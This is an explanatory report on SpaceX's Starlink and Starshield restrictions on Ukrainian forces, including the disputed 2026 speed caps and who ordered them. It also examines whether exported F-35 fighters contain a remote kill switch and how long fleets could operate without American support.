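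Ukrainian fears grew in March 2025, when Washington suspended military aid and intelligence sharing. On 9 March Musk wrote on X that Ukraine's "entire front line would collapse if I turned it off". Radosław Sikorski, the Polish foreign minister, replied that Poland was paying about $50 million a year for Ukraine's Starlink service and would look for other suppliers if SpaceX proved unreliable. Musk answered, "Be quiet, small man. You pay a tiny fraction of the cost." Secretary of State Rubio accused Sikorski of "just making things up" and told him to say thank you, as Notes from Poland (2025) reported.

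Even so, Poland was a large customer. It had provided half of Ukraine's 42,000 terminals, according to the Kyiv Independent. If Sikorski's $50 million covered only those, it came to roughly $200 per terminal each month. Investors had already begun to take a replacement seriously. In the previous week, shares in Eutelsat, a European satellite operator, had at one point risen by 650 per cent.

In the same exchange, Musk promised that "Starlink will never turn off its terminals", however much he disagreed with policy on Ukraine, and that SpaceX would never use the service "as a bargaining chip". He added that the company "would never do such a thing", although Reuters reported that he had ordered a cut-off over part of the front in 2022. The promise, made in a social media post, covered only turning terminals off. SpaceX could still cap speeds or refuse to extend coverage to newly retaken land,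 since both leave the terminals on. Nor did the promise protect Ukraine against an order from Washington, given Musk's 2023 comments about obeying the president. SpaceX kept serving Ukraine while aid was suspended, and the threatened shutdown did not happen.

### Should one executive decide?

Musk feared nuclear war in the autumn of 2022. Some senior American officials also worried that Russia might carry out its threats, a former White House staffer told Reuters. Musk's fear came partly from a conversation with a Russian ambassador, according to a Washington Post passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Walter Isaacson Calls Into Question the Accuracy of His Own Book*. The ambassador had good reason to encourage that fear because Russia was losing ground.

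SpaceX also had a civilian network to protect. DW's *Ukraine updates* (2022) reported that in October 2022 a Russian official said Western commercial satellites could become legitimate targets, and Washington warned that it would respond to any attack. Three months later, Russia's delegate at a United Nations meeting complained that Starlink was guiding drones and correcting artillery fire. SpaceX was selling the service in more than 40 countries, so an attack on the satellites would have harmed households far from the war. The company still saw a business risk in May 2026, when it warned in a filing that looking too close to the American government or military could put off foreign customers, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026).

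Ukrainians objected mainly to who was making these judgements. "It's not up to private individuals or companies to decide what is escalatory," said Andriy Zagorodnyuk, a former defence minister, adding that allies had provided the equipment. Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to Zelensky, argued that the refusal in Crimea had victims because the ships that survived later fired missiles at Ukrainian cities. American officials were also uneasy. "We are living off his good graces," a Pentagon official said in *Elon Musk's Shadow Rule* (Farrow, 2023).

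SpaceX's caution is fairly easy to defend in the case of Crimea, where Ukraine asked it in the middle of the night to extend its network for a major attack, by Musk's account without advance warning. It is much harder to defend in the case of Kherson, where commanders had planned around a working service and nobody told them it was about to stop. A supplier worried about escalation could have warned them first or raised its concerns with the White House. Musk may have raised his, but Reuters could not establish whether he and American officials had discussed the outage.

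The US government has also had reasons to worry about depending on Musk. During a quarrel with President Trump in 2025, Musk threatened to decommission the spacecraft that carries NASA's astronauts. He withdrew the threat, but NASA's lawyers had already felt obliged to consider whether it amounted to notice that he was ending the contract. Lori Garver, a former deputy head of NASA, said the government needed "contractual assurances" that Musk would not cut off services to it.

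Musk apparently disliked part of this role. "How did I get in this war?" he asked Isaacson, saying he had built Starlink so that people could watch Netflix and play video games. Isaacson says Musk then spoke to Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, and General Mark Milley, the senior American military officer, and that they arranged for the US military to take control of some Starlink satellites and services. That gave some decisions to people who answer to an elected president. It did not necessarily make Ukraine's connection safer, because governments have their own aims. If Reuters' sources are right, the US government was ready by February 2025 to trade the connection for minerals.

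## Who limited Ukraine's Starshield service in October and November 2026?

Nobody has accepted responsibility for the limits. The evidence most strongly suggests that Elon Musk told SpaceX to impose the October cap, probably after talking to people in the Trump administration. But that evidence comes from unnamed sources who contradict one another on important points. The November cap is harder to explain because SpaceX denies it exists.

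### From a diplomatic quarrel to a speed limit

The October cap followed a week of quarrels over Ukrainian attacks on Russian oil refineries. President Trump blamed the attacks for high fuel prices ahead of the midterm elections, though most analysts thought the war with Iran was a bigger cause. On 9 October his envoys told Ukrainian officials in Miami that the administration was frustrated with the attacks. The next day Trump said President Zelensky had "better damn well stop", and Musk wrote on X that Zelensky had "gone too far".

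On the night of 13–14 October, Starshield terminals on fast drones began to lose their connection. Interfax-Ukraine's *Pentagon refuses to probe Starlink, Starshield restrictions in Ukraine* gives cut-off speeds of roughly 72 to 161 km/h, depending on the equipment, which puts the usual figure of 160 km/h near the top of the range. One Ukrainian corps had dropouts of 10 to 20 seconds at 110–120 km/h, according to TechRadar.

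Service improved within a day, but only at speeds below the cap. On the evening of 14 October, Mykhailo Fedorov, who had by then left the defence ministry, said that connections at up to 160 km/h were returning (Meduza, *Starshield systems are owned and controlled by the U.S. government*, 2026). On 22 October, Trump announced that Musk had restored Starshield. The next morning, a source in the Ukrainian defence ministry told AFP and other media that terminals were still losing the signal at 161 km/h. Full-speed service returned on 24 October, when the new defence minister, Yevhenii Khmara, said that drones were holding a stable connection above 400 km/h.

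The cap returned in the first week of November, according to *Elon Musk shifts the blame for throttling Starshield in Ukraine*, an Economist article published by Hindustan Times. Zelensky announced it on 12 November and said it had affected the entire front line and occupied territory for several days. Ukraine's chargé d'affaires in Washington, Denys Sienik, said it had taken effect gradually, according to UA.News' *Starshield speed limits apply throughout Ukraine and along the front lines*. By the end of November it covered only occupied territory, where it was still in force in early December.

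Ukraine already could not use Starshield against targets inside Russia. Zelensky complained that a similar limit over occupied land amounted to "partially recognizing the temporarily occupied territories as not ours".

### What a speed limit does to a drone

When the terminal on a drone exceeds the limit, the pilot loses the video and the ability to steer. The Economist reported that on the first night, drones worth millions of dollars drifted until they crashed.

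An interceptor that flies slowly enough to keep its link is too slow to catch its targets. Russia's newer jet-powered drones fly at about 330 to 600 km/h, according to Sega. Ukraine's mid-range strike drones, which attack Russian supply lines, normally fly at around twice the speed cap. Even if they can slow down, they spend longer within reach of Russian air defences.

Ordinary communications continue because they run through stationary dishes. Short-range attack drones are also unaffected because they use ordinary radio over about 15 km. The Sting, an interceptor launched from the ground, still works, according to its maker, because its satellite terminal stays on the ground.

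The cap did not affect the refinery strikes. Cybernews' *Who cut Ukraine's Starshield access, disrupting drone defense?* noted that Ukraine does not use Starlink for those missions. If somebody imposed the cap because of the refineries, they did so to put pressure on Ukraine, and Ukrainian air defence and front-line units suffered the effects.

Reports of lost connections and cancelled missions are much better supported than the most dramatic figures for the damage. The reports came from many units and have a simple, convincing explanation, while the figures come only from Ukrainian officials. One official told Axios that the November restrictions affected 10 per cent of interception missions on the first day, 50 per cent on the second and all of them on the third, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Обмеження в роботі Starshield призвели до зриву 100% українських місій*. The third-day figure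 cannot include interceptors such as the Sting. Zelensky said that the restrictions had halted the use of 2,000 Bars interceptors, according to UA.News' *The U.S. is preparing an investigation into Musk's activities related to Starshield*. That figure is also unverified.

Deaths are even harder to attribute. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the October cut-off had killed Ukrainians, and two senior House Democrats, Gregory Meeks and Adam Smith, said the restrictions had contributed to the deaths of civilians, including children. They may well be right, but in September, before any cap, the Ukrainian air force was already reporting success in only about 60 per cent of interceptions against jet-powered drones. Some of the drones that got through in October would have done so without the cap. Blaming the cap for a particular death would require knowing which interceptor lost its link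 and whether it was likely to have hit its target.

### The competing accounts

Reuters published the first inside account on 16 October. It appeared in The Straits Times as *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*. Four days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that Musk had ordered the slowdown, in an article that Hindustan Times republished as *Musk Ordered Starlink Slowdown That Blindsided Ukraine*. The Economist published a third version in late November.

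| Who | What they said | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters (two US officials, one Western official) | Pentagon leaders received a message from inside the White House that Ukraine's service needed to be slowed | The sources did not say who decided or who carried it out |
| Wall Street Journal (US officials and others) | Musk ordered the slowdown | The sources disagree about whether he acted alone |
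| The Economist (one US government source) | The October decision bypassed the Pentagon and followed no presidential order | Only one source, unnamed |
| Musk | SpaceX restricted Starlink, while the government controls Starshield | Ukraine's drones were losing Starshield |
| Trump | "It wasn't me, and I don't think it was Elon" | He later said he had told Musk to "put it back" |
| Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth | The Pentagon issued no directives | Says nothing about the White House |
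| Secretary of State Marco Rubio | Reports of a White House order are false, and access is Musk's decision | Zelensky says Rubio told him the government had more control than SpaceX |
| SpaceX, in November | Nothing has changed, and any problem is technical | The cap lasted for weeks and followed the line of occupation |

The first two reports could both be true if Musk coordinated with the White House, since someone there could have informed the Pentagon while Musk instructed his own engineers. One of the Journal's sources said that Musk had spoken to several senior officials, including Trump, before he imposed the cap. Others said that SpaceX representatives called the White House afterwards to agree on a message that the two sides had coordinated. A former American official suggested to The Economist that Musk had acted with the "implicit or explicit" understanding of the president, and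 Vice President JD Vance also hinted at coordination. The Straits Times' *Musk ordered slowdown of Starlink service used by Ukraine’s military* noted that Reuters could not immediately verify the Journal's report.

The accounts from Reuters and The Economist's source are harder to reconcile, because they disagree on whether the Pentagon received the message or was bypassed. Perhaps Pentagon leaders heard that the service would slow down, but nobody asked the office that manages the contract to issue an order.

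A person close to SpaceX argued that political officials could not have invented the policy because they did not understand the technology. That is reasonable, but an official who wanted to put pressure on Ukraine did not need to choose a speed. According to Reuters, the message was to slow the service, which left the details to someone who knew how. SpaceX also already used 100 mph as the limit on its ordinary mobile plans.

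A senior official told Reuters that "no such request was ever made by the president", but the White House did not say whether anyone else had made one. Trump's remark about telling Musk to "put it back" weakens Musk's case more than Trump's own, because there would have been little point in asking Musk to restore Starshield if he had no power over it.

Musk's explanation also conflicts with accounts of how Ukraine used the terminals. On 24 October he wrote that Ukraine had used civilian Starlink for offensive strikes, against SpaceX's rules, and that "That loophole was closed last week." Serhii Beskrestnov, now an adviser to Zelensky, called this "very strange", according to The Vanguard USA (2026). He said commercial terminals in Ukraine already stopped working at 70 to 90 km/h, so the army could not have used them for medium-range strikes. SpaceX's own limits earlier in the year had pushed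 drone units onto the more expensive Starshield service. According to The Economist, whenever a drone destroyed its terminal in an attack, its operators told SpaceX, which supplied a replacement under a new contract. SpaceX therefore very likely knew that the terminals were being used in attacks.

Musk could be telling part of the truth if SpaceX began treating some of Ukraine's Starshield terminals as ordinary Starlink terminals. He could then say that he had restricted only Starlink, even though Ukrainian pilots saw Starshield fail. This would fit the speed cut-offs that Ukrainians reported. The lower one, about 72 km/h, resembles the commercial limit inside Ukraine, and the higher one matches the limit on SpaceX's mobile plans elsewhere. But nobody has produced evidence that SpaceX made this change.

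SpaceX's claim of a technical fault is weaker. A mistake in a software setting could produce a precise speed limit, and a botched update could spread over several days. But Ukraine's defence ministry had complained to SpaceX, the press had covered the problem worldwide, and SpaceX had already fixed the same fault in October. By late November the service worked normally on one side of the front and not on the other. Even if the cap began by accident, SpaceX seems to have had ample opportunity to remove it. Musk nevertheless said on 18 November that the rules had not changed.

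Ukrainian officials told the Financial Times that the November cap was meant to put pressure on Kyiv during talks with Russia and the United States in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November. A Ukrainian drone commander told The Economist, "They are trying to train us." If the cap did return in the first week of November, it began before the talks. That timing suggests pressure but is also compatible with other explanations.

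### A government service on a company's network

Musk is right that Starshield is formally a government service. The Pentagon confirmed in June 2023 that it was paying SpaceX for satellite links in Ukraine but withheld the cost and terms, according to *Pentagon confirms SpaceX deal for Ukraine Starlink services* (Albon, 2023). The Pentagon awarded a Starshield contract on 1 September that year, according to *White House Ordered Starshield Limits for Ukraine, Officials Say* (2026), an article on the minor business site Primary Ignition, which cites the research organisation RAND. Military users order the service through the Space Force's Commercial Satellite Communications Office, which issues a task order for each purchase. Ukraine received its first Starshield terminals in 2024, after the Biden administration negotiated an end to the limits over occupied territory.

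Under the 2023 contract, however, SpaceX also runs the service. An Air Force spokeswoman told Bloomberg that the contract covered "end-to-end service via the Starlink constellation", including terminals and network management. *Pentagon discloses military deal with Elon Musk* (2023) quotes her statement, though its publisher, RT, is a Russian state outlet that had its own reasons for publicising it.

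The name Starshield refers both to dedicated satellites that the US government has bought for missile warning and spying, and to a communications service it buys that runs over the ordinary Starlink constellation. Ukraine uses the communications service. Musk wrote in March 2026 that Starshield was "not under SpaceX control" (quoted in SoylentNews, 2026), but he might have been describing the dedicated satellites.

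Britain's version of the Starshield communications service has separate terminals and network gateways but shares satellites, ground stations and cables with Starlink, the British defence ministry told Reuters, according to The Indian Express. Ukraine's version may be even less separate, since The Economist reports that it uses the same receivers as household Starlink. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute compared Starshield and Starlink to rival mobile phone brands whose calls pass through the same masts, according to the Czech broadcaster ČT24.

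The Pentagon itself had faced this blurred boundary during the Iran war. American forces were attacking Iran with LUCAS drones, one-way weapons that cost about $30,000 each and used SpaceX terminals. Within weeks, SpaceX executives argued that the military was paying about $5,000 per terminal for a service worth closer to $25,000, according to a Reuters report published by Military Times, *Pentagon spars with SpaceX over Starlink price hike during Iran war* (2026). The company said the drones flew under conditions closer to those of its aviation plan. Pentagon officials replied that the higher price was a monthly fee designed for aircraft, and that these drones used the connection for minutes or hours before they exploded.

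The Pentagon paid, which almost doubled the cost of each drone. Musk called the report false, but he also said that the drones had improperly used civilian Starlink and blamed their manufacturer. A Pentagon spokesman said that Reuters was wrong but did not say how. Musk's resentment seems to have lasted. In late November, *Iran used SpaceX's Starlink to command its forces and oversee drone attacks* (Ma, 2026) referred to his anger about the military's use of the cheaper service.

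If Reuters is right, the US military accepted a fivefold price rise in the middle of a bombing campaign because it had no comparable supplier. The same lack of alternatives limits its response when SpaceX changes a service without permission. A contract may entitle the government to decide how fast a terminal can travel, but SpaceX's staff operate the software that enforces the limit and can change it overnight. The government can then complain, withhold money or end the contract, but ending it would cut off its own forces.

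The government may have had to complain in this way in October. The Economist's source said the service partly returned only after the Pentagon sent SpaceX a notice of non-compliance, a formal warning that a contractor is not delivering what it agreed to. If the notice exists, it is strong evidence that the contract did not authorise the cap. It would also mean that the government could enforce the contract to some extent, though not in time to save the drones that had already crashed. Trump's reported call to Musk may also have helped restore service.

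The White House could have gotten the cap by asking Musk in a friendly conversation, without using the contract. The officials who manage Starshield might then have learned about the cap from the Ukrainians.

### Which records would show who gave the order?

The first attempt at an official inquiry failed. Four Republican and five Democratic senators asked the Pentagon's inspector general whether any US official had "directed, authorized, approved, or had advance knowledge of" the changes, according to ETV Bharat's *Pentagon Watchdog Tells Lawmakers It Won't Investigate Starlink Slowdowns To Ukraine* (2026). He first suggested that they ask the Pentagon's policy office. That office called the disruption a contractual matter for the Air Force and Space Force, according to The Pulse of NH's *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine* (2026). Those two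 services manage the SpaceX contract. On 27 October, the inspector general declined to investigate.

Congress may learn more, because Democrats won the November elections and plan to investigate once they take control in January 2027. On 13 November Senators Jeanne Shaheen and Chris Coons told Musk to preserve all relevant records since 1 September and to confirm by 30 November that he was doing so, according to International Business Times Australia's *Senate Democrats Order Elon Musk to Preserve Starlink Records*. A week later Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, asked SpaceX whether it had acted alone. His staff had requested a briefing several times without getting a substantive answer, according to The Vanguard USA's *Himes Says Starshield Cuts Put SpaceX Contracts in Question* (2026). Himes expects to chair the committee in January and plans to withhold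 money for SpaceX's government systems until he gets a substantive answer, according to Focus.ua's *Миллиардные контракты SpaceX под угрозой* (2026).

As of early December these inquiries had produced no public finding. *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that NATO could not tell who had imposed the cap either.

The most useful record would be SpaceX's internal log of changes to the Ukrainian terminals' settings. If properly kept, it would show the time of each change, the terminals and area affected, the new speed limit and the employee who approved it. An attached work order or message might show who requested the change. The log could also be used to check SpaceX's claim that nothing changed in November. Shaheen and Coons have asked for these records, including network logs, software changes and anything that identifies who authorised the restrictions.

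The most important government document would be a written instruction to SpaceX from the office that manages the contract, dated before the night of 13 October. If one exists, Musk's account is largely correct. If there is none, and the Pentagon can produce its notice of non-compliance, the October cap probably did not come through any lawful channel under the contract. Neither side's records would necessarily capture a telephone call, so if Musk acted on a hint from Trump, they might show only Musk's involvement.

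## Is there a kill switch in the F-35?

The F-35 probably has no kill switch. Nobody has published evidence that the United States can switch off an exported F-35 remotely, and the Pentagon office that runs the programme flatly denies it. But foreign operators have no known way of searching all the aircraft's software themselves, so the case that there is no switch rests on official assurances and on arguments about why Washington would not want one.

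### How the rumour spread

Four years before the 2025 scare, while Switzerland was choosing a new fighter, the Swiss journalists Häsler and Mäder (2021) asked in *Der Kampfjet ist Teil eines elektronischen Gesamtsystems* whether someone could turn off a modern combat aircraft remotely. They saw the weakness in the electronic system around the jet rather than in the jet itself.

The idea spread much further in March 2025, after Washington suspended aid and intelligence to Ukraine. On 5 March the Belgian newspaper La Dernière Heure asked whether the Americans could ground Belgium's F-35s, and the German tabloid Bild asked whether they could switch off Germany's. According to The Aviationist's *The F-35 ‘Kill Switch’* (2025), some people online claimed that the jet's eight million lines of code hid a backdoor. SOFX, a military news site, linked the fear to reports that Washington had restricted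 targeting data for HIMARS rocket launchers in Ukraine, though withholding data would not show that anyone could disable the launchers, let alone a fighter.

Joachim Schranzhofer, head of communications at the German arms company Hensoldt, gave the claim some authority when he said the switch was "more than just a rumor", as The Defense Post's *Pentagon Dismisses Claims of Remote ‘Kill Switch’ in Exported F-35s* (2025) reported. However, he gave no details of a hidden device. He suggested that the United States could ground the jets by blocking software updates, which would mean withdrawing support, not using a kill switch.

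Two governments publicly reconsidered the F-35 that month, and their leaders did not mention a switch either, as Gizmodo pointed out. Portugal's defence minister, Nuno Melo, worried about limits on "use, maintenance, components", according to a news article on the website of Lockheed Martin, the jet's manufacturer. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the geopolitical environment. Both men doubted that the United States was a reliable supplier, so denying that the jet had a kill switch could do little to reassure them.

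### Who denied it, and how much could they know?

The F-35 Joint Program Office, which manages the aircraft for all its users, gave the firmest denial. "There is no kill switch," it said on 18 March, according to Breaking Defense's *No, there's no 'kill switch'*. About a week earlier, Trevithick and Rogoway had asked the office how Washington could disconnect a country from parts of the programme. It replied with a statement praising the partnership, in nearly the same words as the later one but without the sentence about a kill switch. The office is in a good position to know whether a switch exists, but it would also have every reason to deny it if one did.

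Lockheed Martin at first relied on statements from its customers. On 8 March it emailed journalists, pointing to those from Belgium and Switzerland, and it put the Swiss one on its website. Lockheed Martin's *About the F-35* now calls the kill switch "a false narrative" and lists seven countries that the company says have confirmed they operate, or will operate, their jets with "full sovereign control".

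The customers knew less than this suggests. General Vansina, the Belgian chief of defence, limited his statement to what Belgium had found: "We have no indication that this is possible." The Swiss defence ministry went further and said that nobody could block the aircraft by interfering with its electronics, but it did not say how it had checked, and Switzerland had no F-35s in service. UK Defence Journal expected the first to arrive "in the coming years". In the same statement, reproduced in Lockheed Martin's *Switzerland Can Use the F-35A Independently*, the ministry conceded that complete independence would require Switzerland to develop its weapons and all their components at home.

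The Swiss ministry issued its denial as a correction of press reports, but some of its earlier corrections about the F-35 had proved wrong. For years it dismissed warnings of extra costs as "false" because it believed it had a fixed price. Switzerland later had to accept higher costs, according to blue News' *Fixed price promise for the F-35 crumbles*. In September 2026 a Swiss parliamentary oversight committee, the GPK-N, reported that the negotiators had not involved the procurement office's lawyers. This shows that the ministry could be confident and mistaken about what it had bought, although none of it concerns a kill switch.

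Germany also issued a denial before it had any of the jets. A defence ministry spokesperson said there was "no way to simply shut down the F-35 remotely", Army Recognition reported. The defence minister, Boris Pistorius, later ruled out a switch too, arguing that disabling a customer's aircraft would end American arms exports, according to Ukrinform's *Pistorius rules out possibility of US 'kill switch' for F-35 jets*.

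### What would count as proof?

A single piece of evidence could prove that a kill switch exists, such as an authentic design document, the relevant code, or an aircraft that shut down on command in a controlled test. A jet that failed at a suspicious moment would not be enough, because F-35s often break down for ordinary reasons.

Testimony without details would not prove that there is a kill switch either. In March 2026 Nalan Yazgan said on Turkish television that Turkey could not have got F-35s off the ground in a war because "they" would have prevented it through the software. Yeniçağ's *Canlı yayında Nalan Yazgan'dan dikkat çeken iddia* describes her as an engineer who had worked on Lockheed's F-35 project. Someone with that background might know something useful, but she offered no document and did not explain how the block would work.

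Proving that there is no switch is much harder. Programmers write software as source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler turns it into instructions for the aircraft's computers. An operator who has only those instructions can test how the jet behaves, but cannot test every possible input. Suppose a hidden function responds only to one secret number, 128 binary digits long. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ such numbers, and a tester trying a billion every second would need roughly 10²² years to try them all, so the jet would pass every ordinary test even with the function present.

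Access to the source code would help a great deal, but it would not settle whether the aircraft has a kill switch. Reading eight million lines at 100 lines an hour would take one reviewer 80,000 hours, or about 45 working years. A large team could manage that, but it might miss a switch disguised as an ordinary programming mistake. The reviewers would also have to compile the code themselves, with tools they trusted, to be sure that the aircraft was running the program they had read. Then they would have to examine the chips, and repeat much of the work after every update.

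F-35 customers cannot do most of the inspection and testing that might reveal a kill switch. Trevithick and Rogoway describe sealed electronic boxes that users must return to approved facilities for maintenance, and American policy restricts independent testing. Independent researchers have even less access. In *Dutch defense chief claims F-35 could be "jailbroken like an iPhone"*, Thubron cites Ken Munro of the security firm Pen Test Partners, who noted that private individuals cannot buy an F-35, so outsiders are unlikely to find and publish its flaws.

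In February 2026 Gijs Tuinman, the Dutch state secretary for defence, hinted that his country could get around these barriers, telling a radio podcast that "you can jailbreak an F-35 just like an iPhone". Jailbreaking a device means removing its maker's restrictions so that it can run unapproved software. Technicians who could do that might also be able to search for a kill switch. But Tuinman refused to say more, and The Aviationist's *Dutch Defence Secretary Boldly Claims F-35 Software Could Be ‘Jailbroken’* (2026) called the claim impossible to verify from outside. Business Standard's *Dutch official's 'jailbreak' remark on US F-35 fighter jet sparks fears* noted that he had not said anyone had tried it.

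An air force could check whether the F-35 needs regular permission from the United States by keeping one aircraft disconnected for a long period and seeing whether it still works. The Swiss ministry says that the jet processes its data on board and can fight without a data link or satellite navigation. A long disconnection would test that claim, but it would not reveal a function that disables the jet on command.

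### Britain asks for the source code

Britain tried to get the F-35's software nearly twenty years before the scare. It had become the jet's first foreign partner in 2001, committing $2 billion to its development. In March 2006 Lord Drayson, the minister for defence procurement, told a US Senate committee that Britain would not buy the aircraft without the technology to make it "fit to fight on our terms" (BBC News, *US and UK clash over fighter jet*, 2006). He had reportedly told the Daily Telegraph that if Britain did not control the software, the Americans could in effect have the planes "switched off" without warning (Webster, *vnunet*, 2006).

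Drayson was describing a risk and did not claim to have found a switch. Britain mainly wanted the technology so that it could maintain and upgrade the jets itself. He was also bargaining, as the hearing was about an American plan to cancel an alternative engine that Rolls-Royce was helping to develop for the aircraft. Dawn reported that British ministers were annoyed about that too. His concern about the software was still valid, because a country that cannot read or change the code has to trust whoever can.

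That May, Tony Blair and George Bush announced an agreement in principle to give Britain the classified details under strict secrecy. The House of Commons Defence Committee was still not satisfied in December. FlightGlobal reported that it wanted the government to refuse to sign the next agreement and put most of its effort into a "Plan B" aircraft if Britain did not get the guarantees by the end of the year. By then Britain had spent £560 million on the programme.

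The settlement did not give Britain the source code. The dispute reopened in late 2009, when the United States said it would not release the code to any partner, according to *US Export Controls and Technology Transfer Requirements* (Moore, Young, Ito and colleagues, 2010). "That includes everybody," said the programme's head of international affairs. Instead, a central facility would develop the software and send out upgrades. The British defence ministry replied that it had the data it needed for the time being and was confident of getting the rest.

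Moore and colleagues wondered what other countries should expect if Washington treated its closest ally this way. No partner is known to have received the full code since. Israel has a special arrangement to install its own software on its F-35s, but this does not necessarily let it read all the code already there.

### Would a secret switch be worth the risk?

Nobody outside the programme can inspect everything, so people who doubt the rumour mostly argue that a switch would make no sense for the United States. Their most common argument is Pistorius's point about exports. It is a good argument against using a switch in an ordinary quarrel, because one disabled jet would alarm every other customer. It is weaker against a switch Washington kept for an emergency, such as a customer joining the other side in a war. The United States has also accepted some damage to its reputation before. It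 expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme in 2019 and blocked delivery of aircraft Turkey had already paid for, and other countries kept buying the jet. But Washington did that openly, before delivery, and after a public dispute over Turkey's purchase of Russian air defences. Customers would probably react much more strongly to a secret function in aircraft they already flew.

An enemy might also find the switch. The United States flies the F-35 itself, so a switch in the common software could put its own fleet at risk. The Pentagon could put the switch only in export jets, but then it would have to maintain a separate version and hide it. That would be awkward with a customer such as Switzerland, whose contract promises aircraft of the same standard as everyone else's. Strong encryption could stop an enemy from using the switch without the right key, but it could not protect against a stolen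 key or a mistake in the code. American planners would have to accept that risk for decades.

A remote switch would also need a way to reach the aircraft. A pilot could close the obvious route by turning off the data links, but the jet also has receivers that detect enemy radars, and in principle a designer could make one of them respond to a special signal. The need for a radio path counts against an instant off switch, but an attacker might instead prepare sabotage on the ground. Ground crews load mission data before a flight through the F-35's logistics network, ALIS, or its successor, ODIN, and a harmful instruction could arrive in such a file and take effect later. According to The Aviationist, neither system connects to the aircraft's operational controls. If so, a bad file could not easily stop the engine, though it might still make the jet much less useful in combat.

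An F-35, unlike a drone on a satellite link, can keep flying without contacting its supplier. The comparison with Starshield in Marinero's *The F-35's Software Dependencies* (October 2026) is therefore misleading on this point.

The best reason to doubt that there is a kill switch in the F-35 is still that Washington could cripple a fleet by withholding support. A hidden switch would mainly let it do so faster, and building one for that alone would be very dangerous.

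### The HIMARS comparison

The United States reportedly built a limit into Ukraine's HIMARS launchers in 2022. That report is doubtful, but such a limit is easier to imagine than a secret switch in a fighter. Because it would already be in force, it would need no radio signal, secret key or decision from Washington during a battle, and an enemy could not trigger it.

Ukraine could not test the claim in 2022 because it had no ATACMS missiles to load. F-35 operators could look for similar limits by trying every weapon and function promised in their contracts, as far as American testing rules allow. This would not reveal a secret stop command, because operators would need to know the command to try it.

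## How long would an F-35 fleet stay useful without American support?

A foreign air force that lost American support could probably fly its F-35s much as before at first. Within weeks or months the jets would become more vulnerable to modern air defences, because nobody would be updating their library of enemy radars. A shortage of parts would also ground more of them over time. These are estimates, because no country has yet lost American support while operating the aircraft, and no air force is known to have published a test of how long its fleet would last.

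### Working without ODIN

The F-35 sends and receives data through ODIN, a logistics system that is gradually replacing the older ALIS. According to The Aviationist, aircraft send reports on their condition by radio so that technicians can have the right parts and mechanics waiting. After a flight, ground crews download the intelligence the jet's sensors gathered, and before the next flight they load mission-planning data.

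Trevithick and Rogoway consider this package one of the F-35's most potent weapons. Planners use it to work out the "blue line", a route into enemy territory that accounts for the reach of each air-defence site, the jet's stealth and jamming abilities, and the range of its sensors and weapons. Without the package, a pilot could still plan a route from ordinary intelligence, but would be more likely to fly within range of a radar.

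A disconnected base could not order parts through ODIN or receive new software. Its mechanics could presumably still do the jobs they knew with the parts they had, and record the work by hand. Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Denies the F-35 Has a Kill Switch* claims that losing ODIN could make the jet impossible to fly, while The Aviationist expects it to remain flyable with much more complicated maintenance. The second view is more convincing, because Israel already flies its F-35s outside the network. But Israel made its own arrangements in advance, and another country would have to improvise during a crisis.

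Several customers have built firewalls to keep some national data out of American hands. These protect secrets but do not replace anything the network supplies. ODIN may help more because it does more of its processing on local computers, a design chosen partly because foreign customers disliked sending sensitive data to the manufacturer. How much a base could do alone would depend on which records and programs were already on its machines when the connection failed.

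### How a threat library is made

When an F-35's receivers pick up a signal, its software looks for a match in the mission data file and shows the pilot what kind of radar is transmitting. The file also helps the jet identify targets while transmitting very little, which matters because its own radar can give away its position.

Aronson's *Italians produce first F-35 MDF* describes how a laboratory makes and improves mission data files. Aircraft record emissions during flights, and after landing the pilots review the recordings and report how well the current file worked. Programmers use the recordings and reports to build a new version, which they test on a ground rig containing the aircraft's real electronic-warfare equipment. Simulators feed the equipment imitation enemy signals while a master computer runs the scenario. Staff watch screens like those in the cockpit to see whether the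 jet would have recognised each threat. The air force then loads the finished file onto its aircraft, tries it in the field and reports back.

An F-35 with an old mission data file can still fly. But if an opponent introduces a new radar, or changes the signals of an existing one, after the last update, the jet's software might not recognise the signals it receives or might mistake them for something harmless. Stealth makes the aircraft harder to detect but not invisible, so the pilot still has to stay far enough away from certain radars, and cannot judge a safe distance without knowing the type of radar.

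How fast a file goes out of date therefore depends on the opponent. It could stay useful for years against a country that never changed its radars, but it might be dangerously old within weeks in a war with a capable enemy. The defence analyst Bill Sweetman, quoted in The Aviationist, says updates during a conflict need to be "rapid and frequent".

### The laboratories in Florida

Foreign customers get their mission data files from laboratories at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The US Air Force set up the F-35 Partner Support Complex there in 2016 because partner countries had "no indigenous capability" to make the files, as its director put it in an article from Air Force Reserve Command. On 11 May 2026 a new unit, the 337th Electronic Warfare Squadron, took over this work, according to DVIDS's *350 SWW activates 337 EWS, Inactivates F-35 PSC* (2026).

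The staffing figures below come from the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing's *F-35 Partner Support Complex*, which describes the unit before that change.

| Laboratory | Countries served | Partner staff | American staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia/Canada/UK | Australia, Canada, Britain | 40 British, 20 Australian | 30 |
| Norway/Italy | Norway, Italy | 8 Italian, 7 Norwegian | 35 |
| MDx | All other foreign customers | None listed | 40 |

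*RAF, RAAF reactivate squadron for F-35 reprogramming mission* (King, 2024) reports that the British and Australian air forces turned the first laboratory into a joint unit, No. 80 Squadron, in April 2024, and that Canada was due to join that July. *Allies Strengthen F-35 Mission Data Partnership*, on the F-35 programme's own website, quotes the head of the Royal Air Force, Sir Richard Knighton, as saying at the time that the F-35's fighting capability in Europe and the Indo-Pacific depended on the squadron's work in Florida.

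American policy requires laboratories to develop the F-35's mission data in the United States and restricts independent tests. Security rules also reserve some jobs for American citizens. According to Sweetman, Britain asked for its own reprogramming laboratory, and Washington finally refused in 2009 because it judged that its partners were already committed and would trust it to act in good faith.

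If Washington ended its support, the 75 partner staff could take their experience home, but they would presumably lose access to the simulators and their American colleagues. Britain and Australia would be in the best position to start again. Italy might manage too, although its first team member arrived in 2017 and it did not finish a file of its own until about the end of 2022. Aronson reports that finishing that file would have taken much longer without American help.

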